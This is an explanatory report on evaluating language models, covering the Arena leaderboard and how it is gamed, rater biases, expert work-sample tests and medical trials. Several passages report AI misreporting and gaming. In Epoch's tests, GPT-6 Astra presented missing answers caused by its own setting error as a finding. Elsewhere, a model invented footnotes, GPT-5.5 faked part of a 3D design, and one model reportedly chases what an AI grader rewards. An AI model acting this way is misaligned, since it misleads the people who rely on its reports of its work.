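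The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that it beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C, then A is four times as strong as C and should win 80% of their contests, even if the two have never met. Arena reports strengths on the scale that chess players use. If A wins a share $p$ of its contests with B, its lead in points is

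$$400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This works if each model has a single strength that applies to every contest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, uses an analogy to show how it can fail otherwise. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we can guess who would win a chess match between Tom and Ronald, but not a tennis match.

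Suppose voters prefer model A to model B on 60% of casual prompts and 40% of technical ones. If 80% of prompts are casual, A wins

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%

of the votes. Its lead then depends entirely on the mix:

| Casual / technical prompts | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60% | 70 |
| 80 / 20 | 56% | 42 |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 / 80 | 44% | −42 |
| 0 / 100 | 40% | −70 |

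This is covariate shift, and a single leaderboard score gives no warning of it.

Current rankings show a similar reversal. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's scores for 16 to 22 November 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for general text with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. For building web pages, Claude is first with 1,824 and Gemini is fourth with 1,769, though Claude ran at slightly different settings on the two lists. By the formula, Gemini should win about 53% of text contests between the two, and Claude about 58% of web contests. Gemini's text lead is small enough that a modest change in what visitors ask could remove it.

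What visitors ask changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site opened a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Visitors are disproportionately software developers, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. A limit of 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, kept out longer documents.

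Someone could also change the mix of prompts on purpose. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added prompts in chosen languages to Arena data, up to about a tenth of all contests. Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and Scots prompts moved another from 46th to 32nd. As few as 500 extra prompts could shift a ranking. Choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content also moved models by up to 14 places, so filtering out suspicious, sudden increases in Hungarian prompts wouldn't solve the problem.

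When the top scores are close, a few votes can decide the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) removed two votes, or 0.003% of an older Arena dataset, and a different version of GPT-4 took first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model. The Bradley-Terry model gives such upsets a lot of weight. When a model that should win 95% of the time loses, its score drops far more than it would after losing an even contest. One of the two votes was about ideas for programming projects to put on a student's CV, where either answer might reasonably have won.

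### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the audit. Their most serious finding was that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

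When several versions of a model get noisy scores, the highest score is usually too high, even if the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

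LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

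Luck alone could plausibly produce that figure. A model with about 4,000 votes now has a margin of roughly ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5. On average, the highest of 50 independent scores lies 2.25 standard errors, or about 11 points, above the mean.

Luck is only part of the advantage, however. Real differences between versions don't fade as votes accumulate, and a developer who picks the top scorer picks the version that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena regards this as a service, because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true for people whose questions and tastes resemble those of Arena's visitors, but the points gained this way may mean little for everyone else. In the case of Llama 4, for example, Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was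 "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the publicly released version and changed their rules.

Developers may also train on the prompts that Arena visitors write. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival on 500 difficult Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an LLM judge had done the scoring, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, and MMLU, which is multiple choice, is a poor test of whether the gains carry over to other conversations. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one collection of prompts without learning more facts.

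LMArena's figure for open models' share of the data differs from the audit's mostly because the two define "open" differently. LMArena said the audit had put the share at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. The audit's figure of 8.9% covers only models whose developers release nearly everything. The audit lists another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers disclose less, for a total of 38.6%.

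The audit also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because it freezes a model's record at an old mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models, the contests switched from one type of task to another halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final ranking, including the order of the models that stayed.

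### Preference leaderboards at the end of 2026

The operators have adopted some of the audit's recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, commits the site to publishing a list of retired models. If a developer tested a model before release, the model's score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers can still test several versions privately, and the results of unreleased versions stay private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and for publication of every score.

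Arena also corrects its scores for how often it shows each model, but the mix of prompts still depends on who visits. Separate rankings for different kinds of prompts help more with this. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added eight occupational rankings in November 2025, including law and medicine, and an "expert" ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specific reasoning. Expert prompts are so few that a model could win 70% of them and 49% of the rest and still be about level with its rival overall. The legal ranking is therefore a better starting point for a law firm than the overall one, though its prompts still come from Arena's visitors rather than the firm's clients.

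Arena now reports a range of possible ranks for each model as well as a single rank, which makes near-ties easier to see. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million in June. It sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that payments affect scores. In the same month it introduced an alignment ranking, which covers whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Visitors who vote on a finished answer could easily miss these problems.

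### What raters miss

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to judge the answer. Paid raters have the same difficulty with specialised material or a language they read badly. Unusual inputs make this worse because fewer people know enough to spot a mistake about a rare disease or an obscure area of tax law. Raters may then judge the answer by how well it reads.

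Raters can mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe statements they find easy to process. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used agreement scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete. A rater who likes the prose may give high marks for both without checking either. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam's survey of older systems, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2023), reports a reanalysis of summaries from 2004 in which language quality had almost no correlation with how much of the source the summary covered. Badly written summaries rarely covered much of the source, but well-written ones did not always cover much either.

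Appearance affects votes too. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard adjusted for length and formatting, and the ranking changed. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma(z_A-z_B).$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, $z$ measures a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes. If longer answers win more often, $\gamma$ accounts for that effect, so it doesn't raise $\beta$. That suits a user who wants only the substance. For someone who wants a thorough explanation, some of the length was useful, and the adjusted ranking undervalues it. The adjustment also doesn't correct for votes that favour false answers. Surge AI reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them, citing a case in which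 an invented film quotation won. The company sells human data labelling and has an interest in making amateur votes look bad, so the figure is weak evidence, but the example shows how a fabricated answer can win votes.

Combining ratings can hide severe failures. Suppose model X always scores 4 out of 5, while model Y scores 5 in 95% of cases and 1 in the rest. Y averages 4.8, wins 95% of direct comparisons, and leads by over 500 points on the Elo scale. But if a score of 1 means a dangerous drug dose, a hospital should choose X. Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the problem, because votes don't record how much better an answer was. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that evaluation has mostly focused on picking the best model, not on describing how good it is.

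Raters can't detect some failures just by reading the output. Reiter describes a ChatGPT answer about support for cancer patients in Aberdeen that recommended a real and well-regarded charity but linked to a spam site. A rater would have had to click the link to notice the error.

### Disagreement, experts and cost

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things. If five people score a letter 5 and five score it 1, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had found it mediocre. Reiter suggests recording the spread of opinions when disagreement is genuine. If the high scores for a discharge letter come from doctors and the low ones from patients, the hospital needs two versions, but it can only find this out by recording who each rater is and reporting the groups separately.

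Researchers have to rule out confusion about the task before treating disagreement between raters as genuine. Reiter recommends a pilot with a few people who can say what they found unclear. For complex qualities such as safety, he prefers to agree on definitions with a group of experts before the rating begins, which takes more time and money than sending the task straight to crowdworkers.

Experts are worth the expense when only they would notice the fault. In a 2024 study that Reiter describes, crowdworkers wrote about their struggles with dieting and ChatGPT replied. Nutrition experts judged 15% of the replies inappropriate or unsafe, usually because the advice was unhelpful, made the person feel worse or encouraged bad habits. Few contained factual errors. The health answer that horrified Reiter's doctor had a similar problem, as it mentioned brain tumours and strokes as possible causes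 of ear pain. The doctor would have told the patient to see a doctor if the pain persisted or got worse.

Error annotation makes such judgements more precise. Researchers can list the facts a summary should contain and ask whether each one is there, instead of asking for a completeness rating from 1 to 5. Elangovan and colleagues expect this to give more consistent results and to separate accuracy from style, although they note that a list of facts can't measure whether the text is coherent. The facts also need weights, because otherwise a letter that includes 19 of 20 facts scores 95% even if it omits a penicillin allergy.

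Rare failures take much longer to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one letter in a thousand, the hospital's doctors would have to read about 3,000 letters. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours. LLM judges are much cheaper, but in Guo's study, when ratings were reduced to low, medium and high, the best judge matched people's ratings only 51.5% of the time. Reiter also suggests monitoring deployed systems for unacceptable texts, though he doubts companies will do it.

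Experts can't replace every user. A cardiologist can tell whether a letter about a heart attack is correct, but only the patient can show whether they understood it and took the right tablets.

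## Work samples in which experts grade models on real tasks

Most of the raters described so far judged single answers that they would never have to use. An organisation considering a model for some work needs to know whether it could use the model's output. It can test the model on a sample of that work, much as employers test job applicants.

The hospital, for instance, could take forty discharge letters its doctors wrote last month, give the model the same notes, drug chart and house template the doctors had, and ask consultants whether they would sign the results. The tasks come from the hospital's own files, so there is no need to show that they resemble the real work. The consultants apply the standard they already use for junior doctors, so construct validity is less of a concern than with a "helpfulness" score. These studies take expert time and tend to be small.

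### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, trying to get AI agents to do them. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with over forty settings, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he still thought it would be easier to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into Epoch's newsletter software and then made up the footnotes.

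Ho was the only judge, and his test was whether he would want to use the result. In October 2026 Epoch ran a larger, more formal evaluation of this kind, called the Epoch Automation Reports and described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had about the context a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

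In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch scored models' results against a rubric listing the separate things it would expect of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65% each. In their summary, Hong, Burnham and Bye don't say whether the graders knew which model had produced each result. Graders who know that a machine made a chart may look harder for faults or be more forgiving.

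The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled with both. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A grader looking at the write-up's clarity and interest might well have scored it highly. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but still made a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

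Epoch published a second round on 17 November, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. In an analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the lower standard that Epoch would expect of a contractor. An organisation that buys such analysis from contractors might reasonably count that as a pass.

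Most of these faults are hard to spot without knowing the work. Mollick (2026) tried Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, wrote that he thought it close to expert level on most intellectual tasks done at a computer. He found its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. A grader with a checklist of factual mistakes would miss much of what Epoch's graders marked down.

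### Two models with the same index score

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The top two models on the index in November were the same two that scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

| Round | Model | Share of rubric met | Epoch's benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 166 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 169 |
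| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | roughly tied |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | roughly tied |

The index alone would have given Epoch no reason to prefer either model in November. In October, the index had put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead, and the two models did equally well on the work.

Part of the explanation is that models with equal total scores can have different strengths. Lee split an earlier version of the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's staff write code and make charts more often than they prove theorems. Still, a three-point difference between earlier versions of the models is weak evidence for this explanation of a gap of 17.

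Another possibility is that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at what scoring systems reward than at working out what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is a commentator's impression, backed by mostly negative feedback from users. If it is right, it would explain the pattern Epoch found, because benchmark questions usually state what counts as a right answer and requests from colleagues often don't.

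Chance could also have contributed, because the sample is so small. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the average difference would be

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 9 \text{ points},$$

which makes 17 points a little under two standard errors. If the differences varied by only 20 points, 17 would be nearly three. With a single attempt per task, some of that variation is also luck that a second attempt might reverse.

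The models ranked in the opposite order on a larger set of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although the researchers thought it was bad at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Both results can be right because the tasks are different, but the GDPx result is more relevant to a chip designer.

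### Real questions from doctors

In medicine, experts have graded products that doctors already use. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) compared general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The clinical tools are also built on language models, but they search a curated body of medical knowledge before they answer.

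The first version of the study used 1,000 items from two public benchmarks. OpenAI had made one of them, an OpenAI model was its only grader, and OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first. A journal reviewer called this circular and pointed out that no doctor had judged any of the answers blind. The general models might also have seen the benchmark questions in training.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had typed into an internal version of GPT during routine care. They removed identifying details and put the questions to six systems, including the AI summary that Google shows above its search results. Without knowing which system had written each answer, twelve American physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity to clinicians, and flagged harmful or invented content.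 They produced 1,800 sets of scores, an average of three per answer.

| System | Average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Every statistically significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, and a free search summary did about as well as the two specialised products. The researchers call the physicians' agreement strong, at 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's *W*). This statistic measures how similarly the physicians ranked the six systems, so two physicians could give identical rankings and still disagree about whether a particular answer was safe to act on.

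In the study's published peer review file, one reviewer objected that the clinical tools are built for looking things up, and that a single question answered in free text suits general chatbots better. The researchers also typed questions for the clinical tools into a web browser but reached the general models through a programming interface. Hidden instructions, length limits and safety filters can differ between the two, which may explain some of the gap.

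The researchers replied that they had to use the browser because the clinical tools offer no programming interface, and that the new questions at least came from real clinical work. The reviewer accepted this constraint but thought the problem remained, and suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The reviewer also noted that the study did not compare cost, speed or the quality of citations. Citation quality matters most for a reference tool, since a doctor may open it to find a source she can check. A slightly less complete answer with a sound reference could be more useful to her than a better answer without one.

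Real questions don't fully answer the objection either, because clinicians had chosen to put these 100 questions to a general chatbot. They are a sample of GPT's human deployment distribution, and what doctors type into UpToDate may be quite different. The result is good evidence that a hospital whose doctors already use a general model would gain little by sending the same questions to these clinical tools, but weaker evidence about the questions doctors now look up in the tools.

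Another reviewer worried that a communication score might penalise tools that were never meant to talk to patients. That may be true of the benchmark in the first version, but it can't explain the physicians' scores, because the physicians rated clarity for clinicians and OpenEvidence still averaged only 2.84. The same reviewer cited a separate safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one, so general models don't rank first on every benchmark.

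No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, but 100 questions are too few to rule out rare harm, as are the hospital's 200 letters.

### GDPval and the question of whose standard

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, whereas Epoch and NYU Langone each supplied tasks from one organisation. OpenAI built it from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's finished product with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and record which they prefer or whether the two are equally good.

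In 2025 the best models were approaching the human experts on GDPval. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them. Models have improved a lot since then, so GDPval can show little further progress against its human baseline. In November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards", but that month GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch's standard for employees on any of Epoch's tasks.

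These claims are compatible because they use different standards. A model matches a professional on GDPval if experts like its work as much as that one person's, which may also have faults. To pass at Epoch, it has to satisfy every item on a list. Epoch's standard is closer to what a manager needs to know before she stops checking the work, while GDPval's is closer to what she needs when choosing between a model and a freelancer she has never met.

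Epoch's test may also be harsher than the one its staff face. Ho says he usually gets lots of helpful comments on his drafts, while the models in the October study got none. If staff reach the standard only after a round or two of comments, part of the models' shortfall comes from comparing first drafts with finished pieces. Grading employees' first drafts alongside the models', with the names removed, would show how large that part is.

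Ho argues that benchmarks need quick, automatic scoring, which restricts them to tidy tasks. He says this is why models match experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remains muted. He seems right about tidy tasks, but his economic argument is weaker, because companies can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works. Automatic scoring also can't be what limits GDPval, because its main comparisons rely on human experts. Kan and colleagues object that choosing fields by their share of GDP gives too much weight to work that can't justify the price of the strongest models. They therefore leave out government and real estate, which makes their results less useful to a council or a letting agent.

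OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval, but it agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center explains that finished work is especially hard for an LLM to judge, using an example in which GPT-5.5 faked part of a 3D design project and the fake wasn't visible in the picture it submitted. To catch it, a grader had to open the project file and inspect the shapes, which a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do. Hong also found that models in Epoch's November round preferred their own output to better work by people.

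### Partial credit and usable work

Hong and colleagues warn against taking an average of 65% to mean that a model can do two-thirds of the job. The items a model meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece included in that average.

A rough calculation shows how quickly small gaps add up. Suppose a task has ten rubric items, and the model meets each one independently with the same probability:

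| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The true chance of a clean result is probably higher than the table shows, because a model that misunderstands the request will miss several items at once. But the table suggests that models could start producing usable work rather suddenly. Nearly all the work would still need repair after an improvement from 65% to 82%, but a manager could accept most of it as is after an improvement from 95% to 99%.

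Some evaluators give no partial credit. In the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs, people judge whether a model's version of a whole freelance project is acceptable. Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. A pass rate is easier to act on than a rubric score, but it discards information, because a project that needs five minutes of tidying counts the same as a useless one.

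The value of a nearly correct output depends on how much work it takes to fix. If an article takes a day to write from scratch, a draft that takes two hours to check and two to fix saves half the day. Ho, by contrast, found so many small errors in his article that fixing them seemed like more trouble than rewriting it. Rubric scores and pass rates don't measure the time saved, so measuring it requires a study that times people working with and without the model.

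### How evaluators choose the tasks

Epoch dropped one task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but it affects how to read the result that no model met the standard on any task, because a task that a model passes is liable to be dropped. The effect on the average is smaller. Adding a twelfth task with full marks to eleven that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%.

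The remaining tasks reflect the standards of one small organisation with firm views about charts and prose. Another employer might have accepted Fable 5.1's crowded graph or rejected a report that Epoch would have published. To address this, Ho proposes that people in many occupations run the same exercise on their own work. Their scores couldn't be averaged, since each would use a different standard, but a law firm would learn more from testing models on twenty of its own files than from Epoch's average score.

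All of these studies also favour work that someone can hand over whole. To set a task, an evaluator has to write down what is wanted, collect the material and define when the job is finished, so a person has done some of the work before the model starts. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, where staff prepare by thinking up questions in advance. That would make a good test task, but if a model took it over, the hard part of the job would become listening to the guest's answer and thinking of a good follow-up. Similarly, the hospital can grade the model's discharge letter against the notes, but someone first had to ask the patient which tablets she was actually taking.

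## Randomised trials with the public on medical decisions

A patient who consults a chatbot at home chooses which symptoms to mention, with nobody to ask her about her medication. After reading the reply, she decides whether to call an ambulance or go to bed. Researchers can use a randomised trial to test whether the chatbot improves that decision. They randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do without one, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average, and then compare the decisions each group makes.

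### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial from Oxford between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. All three models were current at the time but are now far behind the best.

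Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. Every scenario also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so that participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a trip to A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

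The participants were 1,298 British adults, who imagined that they were the patient. The researchers assigned 340 of them to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+. The other 301 formed a control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 per group. For each scenario they chose one of the five responses and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was in the answer key, even if others were wrong.

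When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often as chatbot users but was clearly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio means about 47% of the control group did.

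For a patient, choosing the right response matters more than naming the illness. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the best response in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Even a user who told GPT-4o everything and followed its advice exactly would have made the wrong choice more than a third of the time. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

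Bean and colleagues found that using a chatbot didn't improve people's choices. In the survey afterwards, though, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. A study that only asked users for their opinion would have made GPT-4o look helpful.

One objection to the trial is that none of the participants were ill. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts, while a participant earning £2.25 has to find that detail in a page of text and make the effort to type it. This could explain part of the performance gap between the models alone and the people using them. It can't easily explain why the control group was better than the model users at naming conditions, because its members read the same scenarios for the same pay.

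### Where the correct answers were lost

The transcripts show how often a model mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. Part of the overall loss is due to relevant conditions that never came up, and the rest is due to conditions that came up but that the user left out of their answer.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in the chat | User named one at the end | Lost before the model's reply | Lost after it |
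|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29 points | over 31 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32 points | over 32 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 18 points | over 38 points |

The chat figures have margins of error of about six points, so the two losses may be equal for GPT-4o and Llama 3. For Command R+, most of the loss clearly came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

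Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see why relevant conditions did not come up. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. One user with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which did little to prompt the model to list other possibilities.

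The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, although they had little to do with the case. Another recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. In the most alarming example, two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one user said that the headache had come on suddenly. If that detail changed the advice, the episode is also an example of missing information, since a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

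Once the model had replied, users had to decide which of its suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Users therefore picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance. They had little basis for choosing, since a wrong suggestion can read just as well as a right one, and at least one participant explained that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

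Some users did better, including one with a scenario about kidney stones who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, redirected it and reached the right answer.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams, and MedQA is a popular collection of them. Bean and colleagues gave the same three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

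People in the trial had difficulty working out what to mention to the model and deciding whether to believe its answer. An exam question removes both difficulties because it supplies the relevant findings, usually in medical language, and the model's choice is the final answer.

Bean and colleagues also found that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how users did across the scenarios. This is weaker evidence than the gap in the averages, because there were only ten scenarios and exam scores based on so few questions are poor predictors. The score for tinnitus was based on six questions, so one more right answer would have raised it by 17 points.

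Simulated users should do better, because they at least hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models before answering the same questions as the human participants. Across 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best response 57.3% of the time.

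The simulation reproduced some of the loss. The models alone had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, and that rate fell by 34 points with simulated patients and by more than 60 with real people. A developer who relied on the simulation would have known that conversation lowers performance but would have badly underestimated how much.

The simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios real patients would find hard. If both groups found the same scenarios hard, real patients would score about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For choosing the best response, real patients scored only 2 to 3.3 points higher, depending on the model, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores showed no relationship. The simulated patients' responses also varied far less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of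 model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

Liao and Xiao accept simulated users if developers check them against real ones, and this simulation failed the check. It used one model and one set of instructions, so a better simulation may be possible, perhaps one that imitates users who forget details and get bored. Until somebody validates one, even a large number of simulated conversations gives little assurance about how a chatbot will perform with real users. For example, *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed doctors' flowcharts correctly in 99.1% of 37,200 simulated tests. This is good evidence that the chatbot can follow a flowchart when its user behaves like a language model, but real patients may behave differently.

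### SymptomAI and the value of asking questions

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could ask for them. Google tested this in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which offered a symptom-checking chatbot to American users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Users described their own symptoms, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model that was already old when the study ended.

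The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation and replied much as Gemini normally would. Two worked through the questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the pain started and what makes it better. One of these kept to a fixed list, and the other could phrase its questions freely. The remaining two chose their own questions, and one of them showed the user a provisional list of diagnoses after every reply.

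Users could report a diagnosis from a healthcare provider straight after the chat or two weeks later, and 1,228 did. Three family doctors reviewed 517 of these cases. They counted the chatbot as correct if the reported diagnosis was among the five it ranked as most likely. The two versions with standard medical questions were correct in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each of these four versions did significantly better than the one that let the user lead the chat.

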